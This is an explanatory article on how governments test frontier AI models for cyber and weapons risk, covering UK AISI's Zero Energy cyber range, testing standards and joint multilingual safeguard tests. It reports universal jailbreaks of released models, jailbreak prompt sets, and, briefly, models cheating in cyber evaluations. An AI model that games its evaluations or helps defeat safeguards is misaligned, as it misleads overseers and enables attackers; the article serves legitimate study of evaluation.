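# International Coordination of Security Testing for Frontier AI Models

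## What security testing of a frontier model is, and who carries it out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. GPT-6.2 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, is an example as of December 2026. Security testing checks whether such a model could help someone cause serious harm, chiefly through cyberattack or through biological and chemical weapons, and whether the protections around it work. Developers test their own models and also bring in private firms. Since 2023 governments have tested them too, through bodies generally called AI safety institutes. Each institute has its own tests and makes its own arrangements with developers, so institutes in Washington or Tokyo do not automatically accept a finding from London.

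The tests come in two kinds. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguard test measures how well those safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. In spring 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran both on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute found that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. The technology news site The Decoder reported that in the safeguard test, the testers needed six hours to build a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round a model's safety rules, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Either result alone would be misleading, because a very capable model may have good safeguards, and weak safeguards matter little on a model that can do no harm.

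Security testing is narrower than AI safety in the everyday sense. It does not cover whether a model discriminates between groups of people, whether it spreads falsehoods, or how it affects jobs. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that UK AISI's scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He listed their subjects as weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control. Loss of control is a borderline case, because a model can escape its operators' control without a malicious user. UK AISI's index of publications also includes work outside Kyle's list, on flattery in chatbots, voters who ask chatbots about politics, and office productivity, so whether a test counts as security testing depends on what it tests rather than on which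 institution runs it.

### The stages of a government test

Testers need the developer's permission to access a model that runs only on the developer's servers. In Britain and the United States, developers have granted this permission voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with UK AISI and with CAISI, the American institute in the Commerce Department. British ministers have so far preferred to request cooperation rather than require it. In October 2026 they promised stronger protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. A month later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping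 point. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he still only asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation.

A government can test an open-weight model without asking the developer for access, because anyone can download the model's files. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one such model, the Chinese model Kimi K3, in July 2026.

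A pre-deployment test takes place before a model's public release, while the developer can still repair the model or hold it back. The term refers to when the testers had the model, and the public may not learn the result until after the release. According to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute published its findings about two weeks after the model went on sale.

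Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor traffic and block what looks harmful. For a capability evaluation, testers want these safeguards disabled. If a model with its safeguards on fails to break into a network, the tester cannot know whether it was unable to or declined. UK AISI has explained that it disables developers' cyber classifiers to assess a model's maximum capability, and that this has been common practice in the field. For a safeguard test, the protections stay on because they are what is being tested.

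The tester then chooses the elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget used to bring out a model's full ability. Testers usually count the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A larger budget gives the model more room to try again after failing. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, in April 2026, it allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute later found that raising such limits changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve, and the apparent speed of progress. Results are therefore hard to compare across borders, since institutes in two countries could correctly report different abilities for the same model if they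 used different budgets.

The tester then runs the model and scores its performance. UK AISI's early cyber tests adapted public "capture the flag" challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the player hunts for a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on because these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring badly. It replaced them with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which the tester measures a model's hacking ability from first access to final goal. The tester can score a run as pass or fail, or record how far the model got through a chain of steps. Testers repeat the run because a model behaves differently each time.

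In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached the goal as well as whether it did.

The results can go to three audiences. The developer usually gets them in a form it can act on. CAISI, for example, found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI describes this as part of a rapid exchange for fixing such flaws. Testers cannot always verify the fixes, though. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. Government is the second audience. Burnham, for example, saw the institute's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before he spoke to Parliament.

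The public sees only selected and aggregate results. UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak grew roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Testers still found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

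### Zero Energy

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute acknowledged at the time that its ranges were easier than real targets because they had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that the institute planned to build hardened and defended environments instead.

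Zero Energy, one product of that plan, took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI made it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the fullest account of the set-up. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The model starts on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login credentials. It is told only its goal, which is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone.

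The range also has no planted attack path. In the institute's earlier ranges, the designers had arranged a sequence of vulnerabilities for the model to find, so a solution existed. In this one, nobody could be sure before the first run that there was a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network whose design had passed a security review.

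UK AISI published the outcome on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's solves took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

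Many headlines gave a time of about five hours, which is the fastest single run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts that run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, and gives the median further down. The median is a better guide to a typical attempt. A model with a true success rate of 78% would produce 12 successes in a row about one time in twenty, so the perfect scores show that GPT-6.2 Astra solves this range reliably, but not that it always would. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but both Astra models did so the first time it tested them.

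The institute's researchers also concluded that the findings support classing both models at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The threshold for that level concerns a model's ability to develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets on its own. In effect, a government body used a company's own threshold to check the company's rating of its product.

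A second evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, by the private firm Irregular, shows how much the choice of test matters. In the British evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large but less complete improvement. On the firm's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" class. Both evaluations found a large advance, but a reader would need both to learn that the model could take over a hardened network every time and still failed many other challenges.

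### What the limits do to the result

UK AISI attached a long list of caveats to Zero Energy, and they do not all push in the same direction.

Because the safeguards were off, the result measures the model's ability and gives little evidence of what a member of the public could get from the released version. On a set of jailbreak attempts that OpenAI runs itself, the released GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are hard to convert into the odds of a successful attack, because a long intrusion gives the safeguards many chances to refuse, while a patient attacker can keep rephrasing. The safeguards will also matter less once openly downloadable models reach comparable cyber ability, because users can remove them from those models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects this to happen during 2027,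 based on UK AISI's estimate that such models trail the frontier by four to six months.

The machines ran automated protection, which is an improvement on The Last Ones, but there was no security team to notice an intruder and respond. This is probably the largest gap between the range and a well-run organisation. A median solve of 15 hours would give an alert team a long time to notice something odd, but the test provides no evidence on whether a team would do so. Haigh said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security operations team, or that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

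A misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended, although still without credentials. The institute describes this as a starting position of "assumed compromise", in a passage reproduced in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore mostly measured what a model can do once it has a foothold. It is weak evidence about breaking in from outside, which is how several news reports described it. Security professionals do test networks from an assumed foothold, because intruders often get one by other means, so the result is still useful, though it is not the one the designers set out to get. The next version of the range will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

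Several smaller departures from reality also made the simulated network easier to attack. Its systems lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards, and one built-in Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. Other features made the network harder to attack. It was small and tidy, with no ordinary users to make errors and no forgotten old equipment, and Haigh noted that it may have been more secure than many live corporate networks. The network had no cloud services, which is unusual today and could help or hinder an attacker.

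The institute thinks its testing did not elicit the models' full ability. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human expert steering the model could each have improved the scores, so it asked readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reported. That is fair for the models' ability on this range, but defended networks and working safeguards could push the success rate of real attacks well below what UK AISI saw. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British corporate networks unaided, which is a more modest estimate than the headlines or the perfect scores would suggest.

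### The institutes

UK AISI is the best-documented government tester. It is a directorate of DSIT, not a regulator, and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to its purpose. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Several other governments have set up comparable bodies, and most belong to the Network, which was founded in November 2024. The Network's joint exercises are the main experience so far of testing across borders. The table lists the institutes of five countries and the European Union's nearest equivalent; France, Singapore and South Korea also have institutes.

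| Country or union | Founded | Names | Parent body | Basis of testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 2023 | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute since February 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consent |
| United States | 2023 | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since autumn 2026 | Department of Commerce | Consent, through voluntary agreements |
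| Japan | 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Consent |
| Canada | 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Consent |
| Australia | 2025 (announced) | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Consent |
| European Union | 2024 | AI Office | European Commission | Law, under the AI Act |

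The British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names, as has the Network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In Britain the official reason was focus. Kyle argued that businesses adopt only technology they can trust, that the gravest risks are matters of national security, and that the public would expect the institute to work on those and stay out of arguments about free speech. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*, a Spanish-language report that relies on unnamed officials, treats the change as a way of moving closer to the Trump administration, whose vice-president had attacked "excessive" AI regulation at a summit in Paris that same week. The source is thin, but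 the timing fits, and both explanations could be true. The American renaming four months later was openly political. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented it as freeing innovators from censorship and regulation. The word "Standards" in the new American name also suits a department whose work includes measurement. Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival*, a Romanian summary of an article in the journal *Nature*, reports some researchers' worry that the emphasis on security pushes discrimination, disinformation and the opacity of AI decisions into the background. Not every government has dropped the word "safety". Japan and Canada have kept it in their institutes' names, and Australia chose it for a new institute after Britain and the United States had given it up.

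## What makes a testing standard recognised

No law obliges any of these institutes to accept another's results. A testing standard, meaning a written, agreed method for running a test and reporting its result, would make acceptance easier. It is recognised only when parties other than the tester accept its results, by custom, contract, law or treaty. Developers have complained that the British and American institutes share no such standard. OpenAI and Anthropic repeated the complaint when they submitted models to UK AISI, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

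### Five things that people call a standard

People use the word "standard" for five different things, and a government can accept some and reject the rest. The table shows what each one was in the Zero Energy test.

| Part | Question it settles | In the Zero Energy test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Which tasks does the model face? | A simulated company network, with administrative control of the research zone as the goal |
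| Protocol | How does the tester run them? | Safeguards off, 12 runs per model, a foothold without login credentials |
| Reporting format | What does the tester publish, and in what form? | Number of solves, median time, tokens and cost, and a list of caveats |
| Threshold | What result triggers action? | OpenAI's "Critical" level, which UK AISI applied to OpenAI's models |
| Certificate | Who vouches for the result? | Nobody formally; UK AISI published findings and issued no certificate |

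If a benchmark's tasks or answers reach a model's training data, the model may score well from memory, so an institute that shares a benchmark abroad has to trust the recipient to keep it private. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, started a programme in 2026 that tests models on data their developers have never seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme begins with models that handle images as well as text.

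The protocol affects the score as much as the tasks do. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the protocol as covering the choice of test items, the prompt format, the way the tester queries the model, and the scoring.

Governments can accept the same test results and still set different policies. Suppose three governments agreed on the benchmark, the protocol and the reporting format. All three would read that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A government that restricted any model able to take over a hardened network unaided would restrict both. One that worried mainly about cheap attacks, and set its threshold at $200, would restrict only GPT-6.2 Astra. A government that required proof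 of success against an alert security team would restrict neither, because the test network had no defenders.

These thresholds are invented, but British officials drew different lessons from the real result. UK AISI supported the "Critical" rating, while Peter Haigh cautioned about the missing security team. Both positions are consistent with the same runs, and each could support a different threshold.

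Ideally, a threshold would be based on a calculation of how likely a capability is to cause harm, and how much. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, breaking an accident down into smaller failures and giving each a probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method transfers badly to frontier models because it needs failures that engineers can specify in advance. They compare two newer proposals, one that estimates risk scenario by scenario and one that uses a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each stage of an attack depends on the stages before it. They report no consensus on best practice, so for now thresholds rest largely on judgement. Governments with different exposure to attack, or different stakes in the AI industry, have reasons to judge differently. Companies already do, and Özcan, Petropoulos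 and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

The certificate is the least developed part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting by outside assessors as sparse and inconsistent, with details that depend on each auditor's agreement with the company, and finds that only a few developers take part. It is also unclear what a certificate should cover. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note that a model's risk depends partly on how its developer uses and governs it internally, which testing through an outside connection cannot reveal. They want independent evaluators to have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Such a certificate would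 certify a company's practices, with a cyber range score as one piece of evidence among many.

### Routes to recognition

A testing standard can gain recognition fastest through common use by developers, since each developer decides for itself whether to adopt it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) into the public domain about a month after the EU finished the Code of Practice on which the framework draws. A developer that adopts a shared method gets results that customers can compare with a rival's, and may be able to avoid repeating a test for every institute. But a developer can also stop using the method at any time. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published no assessment against its own safety framework when it released its most advanced open-weight models of early 2025.

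Adoption by a standards body takes longer. The main international bodies, ISO and IEC, write AI standards in a joint committee, and national standards organisations vote on the drafts. Even the last steps are slow. Voting on the final draft of one document on AI testing ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the document took effect on 3 November. A developer that complies with a standard can point to a method that buyers and regulators in many countries know, but it gains no legal protection unless a law or contract refers to the standard.

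The law can protect developers who follow a recognised standard. In the European Union, the Commission requests a standard, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft and vote on it. The Commission then reviews the text and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Once a standard is cited, an AI system built to it is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the AI Act, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. This presumption is the most valuable reward on offer to a developer. The Commission asked for the first AI Act standards in 2021, but *Standard Setting*, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, describes the drafting as behind schedule.

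A government can also write testing into its contracts, which takes months rather than years because the purchasing agency decides alone. Developers that accept the testing gain the right to sell to the government. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other US agencies, announced a partnership with CAISI to evaluate models before agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that GSA was also circulating a draft clause that would let the government evaluate a supplier's system for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing. GSA did not answer FedScoop's question about the scoring rubric, so suppliers might have to accept a test without knowing its method.

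The treaty route is the hardest, since states must negotiate a text and then usually ratify it. No treaty yet sets a testing standard for frontier models. The closest agreements came from the 2024 Seoul summit, where 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement and 16 developers signed safety commitments. Neither is a treaty, and Jackson and colleagues say the commitments largely leave the method of assessment undefined. A treaty could give developers one test that counted in every member country, though narrower mutual recognition agreements could do the same.

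### Where the written standards stand in late 2026

NIST's main guidance for testers, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software scores the answers. NIST issued it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the Network was still citing the January draft. Compliance is voluntary. A tester who follows the draft defines an objective, chooses benchmarks that fit it, runs them, and then analyses and reports the results. Researchers at Princeton University commented that accuracy is too narrow a goal and urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective too. A related document, AI 800-3, offers a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty in a benchmark score, which NIST illustrated with results from 22 frontier models. Neither document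 gives a method for human experts trying to break a model's safeguards.

NIST also writes "zero drafts", which are proposals for a standards body to develop further. It hopes to involve more people this way and reach agreement faster. The pilot began in March 2025 with two subjects, public documentation of models and datasets, and testing. The documentation draft went out for comment in July 2026. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of that month, so it did not yet set any requirements for testers. Even the finished version will be a general framework. NIST's *Outline* moves specific test methods to an appendix, on the grounds that they are diverse and some are immature.

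In May 2026 NIST assigned the testing draft to one of six task groups in its reorganised AI consortium and revived another group on chemical and biological security. It is hard to predict what they will produce, because the consortium had about 280 members and, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had published no record of their meetings or results. NIST's newest draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until October, may work against common tests. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing customised assessments, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests. This could improve each organisation's tests but make the results harder to compare.

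The ISO/IEC work is further along, but it is general. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 took effect in November 2025. According to the ISO/IEC (2025) summary, it applies an older software testing series to AI, and has testers identify a system's risks and choose test practices to suit them. Part 3, on verification and validation, reached a second final draft in 2026. Part 7, on red teaming, is the closest to a safeguard test. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from the certification company SGS, says that Part 7 will codify structured adversarial testing. Under the ISO/IEC project plan, it will give guidance on choosing objectives, identifying lines of attack and carrying out the assessment. In August 2026 the German standards institute still listed Part 7 as an early work item, so testers cannot follow it yet.

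The European standards with legal force behind them mostly support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and not its rules for general-purpose models. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two bodies took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They adopted one standard, EN 18286 on providers' quality management, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it applied from 14 October, but that date is unconfirmed. The standard gives no method for testing a frontier model.

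For frontier models, the EU relies instead on the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets more specific requirements than any of the documents above. The Code, finalised in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. However, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since August 2026.

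The Code binds the developers that sign it and affects outside testers indirectly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, reduce the chance of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, and match the abilities of likely misusers. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: a model already proven comparably safe, and a failure to find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code also requires evaluations to be internally valid (the score reflects the ability and not a flaw in the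 test), externally valid (the score holds outside the test) and reproducible (another team can obtain the same score).

The Code is less clear about how to meet these demands. For risk modelling, it calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, as Jackson and colleagues point out. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles practices that might make tests valid and reproducible, but they are only suggestions. Two signatories could therefore follow different protocols in good faith and both claim to comply.

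There is less shared work among developers, and much of it comes from outside the companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's policy might look like. It draws first on the EU Code, then on common elements of existing company policies and on California's frontier AI law, SB 53. METR's earlier version has a section on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and suitable tests. Developers are not required to use either version. The Code is also becoming a reference point outside Europe. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, three of them Chinese, against the Code's requirements.

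### Are formal standards too slow?

A common objection is that frontier models change faster than committees can write. The drafting times give it some support.

| Text | Started | Stage reached | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European standards for high-risk AI | 2021 | One adopted in July 2026 | About 5 years |
| ISO/IEC part on red teaming | April 2025 | Early work item in August 2026 | 16 months, unfinished |
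| NIST zero draft on testing | March 2025 | Outline in July 2026 | 16 months, unfinished |
| EU Code of Practice | Autumn 2024 | Final in July 2025 | 9 months |

Models have been solving tests much faster than committees can write them into standards. At the end of 2025 DSIT reported that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%, and that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, task length would grow fourfold in 16 months and about 180-fold in five years. Less than eight months passed between the first solve of one cyber range, The Last Ones, and the published solves of another, Zero Energy. If a committee had started writing either range into a standard in early 2025, it would probably have finished after the best models could solve it. A solved range can still show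 when cheaper or openly downloadable models reach the same ability, but it can no longer rank the strongest models.

The usual reply is that this argument applies to task sets, while protocols and reporting formats go out of date more slowly. Readers of the Zero Energy results needed to know how many runs the tester made, what budget it allowed, whether safeguards were on and where the model started, and they will need the same facts about the next range. The ISO/IEC document relies on a similar assumption by adapting a series on testing ordinary software, and the Code's rule on elicitation does not depend on any particular benchmark.

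The reply is sound but incomplete, because protocols also become outdated. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a standard that fixed the token budget at that figure would already have been too low. Testers also have a new reason to read through the runs before accepting a score, because models have cheated. A rule that testers must state their budget, and whether performance was still rising when it ran out, would last longer than a fixed number. But such a rule would let testers choose different budgets, so their scores would remain hard to compare. Standards writers could put the lasting rules in the main text and the figures in an annex that they revise often. NIST's plan to keep specific methods in an appendix would allow this, although NIST chose that approach because the methods were immature. Nobody has used a formal protocol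 for frontier models long enough to measure how fast it becomes outdated, so the reply rests more on reasoning than on experience.

Governments can also produce guidance quickly when it is only advisory. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency CISA published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training or evaluation. The work followed a NIST workshop in May (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). In about five months, the agencies agreed on a definition of a new kind of incident, in which the AI system is the source of the harm rather than its target (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). UK AISI also issued technical guidance in October, on gaps in frontier model evaluation (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).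 However, the American practices are voluntary and don't give developers the legal protection that a European standard can.

The EU Code is the best counterexample to the objection. Its chairs, whose statement the Future of Life Institute reproduces, say they finished the text nine months after their appointment, and it gives developers a way to comply with a binding law. But the Code leaves open some of the hardest technical choices, including what counts as state of the art in risk modelling, and settling them would probably have taken longer.

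## What the institutes' joint tests did and found

Written standards leave many choices to the tester. The best evidence of how much those choices matter comes from three joint exercises that the Network organised between November 2024 and July 2025, in which several AI safety institutes tested the same models and compared their methods.

### The Network's beginnings

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced the Network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. According to TIME, Britain and the United States had announced the first institutes six months earlier. The Network's founding document was the Seoul Statement of Intent, a declaration on cooperation in AI safety science. Germany and Italy had signed it and were potential members. But in September, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed that Kenya would take the last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute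 International Network* (2024), by the Washington research institute CSIS. The ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union.

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), the members described themselves as technical organisations and said they wanted to start a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety. A U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet gives an idea of the first priorities, listing more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images and sound that AI produces), a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and the findings of a first joint test.

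The American and British institutes also tested unreleased models together, outside the Network. In November and December 2024 they published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Unreleased models are the most important case for security testing, whereas the Network's exercises mostly used models that anyone could download.

### The pilot of November 2024

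*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led. In October and November 2024, all three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from the American company Meta, and their technical staff met every week. They used three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths word problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model invents answers. MMMLU covers fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but accepted this because they wanted to study the process of joint testing.

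For the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points.

| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Maths, after the teams corrected their code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
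| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

To find the cause, the teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, the gap between the highest and lowest maths scores fell to 1.6 points. The model was the same throughout, so a reader who saw only the first scores would have mistaken a software problem for a disagreement about the model.

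The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the Singaporean team gave basic instructions and four examples. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions to the benchmark. Its score was 9.4 points above the British one. The British team reported a margin of error of 0.4 points and the American team one of 0.3, so the effect of the prompts was more than twenty times either margin. Such margins cover only chance variation within one set-up, so they do not show how much a different set-up would change the score.

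All of the reading scores are valid. The American figure is more useful to a government that wants to know the most a model can do, because the tuned prompts brought out more of the model's ability. The British figure may be a better guide to what a casual user would get. The institutes suggested reporting a range of scores across different prompting strategies, which would show readers both. They also discussed writing down the method before testing begins, so that teams find their differences early.

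The American institute ran the MMMLU test. Llama did better in English than in any other language and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and used them in the next exercise.

### Ten languages, February 2025

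The Network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. The main part tested whether a model's safeguards hold when users write in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Singapore's institute led the work and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

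The institutes started from 699 English prompts in five categories of harm: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the nine translations were incomplete, so the total was over 6,000 prompts but short of the full 6,291. Staff at the institutes translated the prompts or checked machine translations. Singapore then ran all the tests, and a third model, used as an automated judge, labelled whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew each language also labelled the replies, and their labels overrode the judge's when the two disagreed.

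Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, including in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with less training data. For both models, the share of acceptable replies stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property. The paper does not show which scores belong to which model.

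These differences are small enough that problems with the method could explain some of them. The headline results come from one run per language, though the institutes repeated the test a few times in some languages and judged the results consistent. Most languages also had few annotators, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In the jailbreak test, the testers put the model's standing instructions and the user's message into a single message, whereas developers normally provide them separately. This made it less clear which instructions the model should obey.

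Translation also caused problems. A literal translation can leave an English name in the middle of a Telugu sentence, or refer to a Japanese media figure unknown to users elsewhere. The model then receives a prompt that no real user would write, so its reply is weaker evidence about its safeguards. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture. This makes the prompts more realistic, but the test is then no longer quite the same in each language, and they acknowledge that full equivalence is hard to achieve even by rewriting prompts from scratch.

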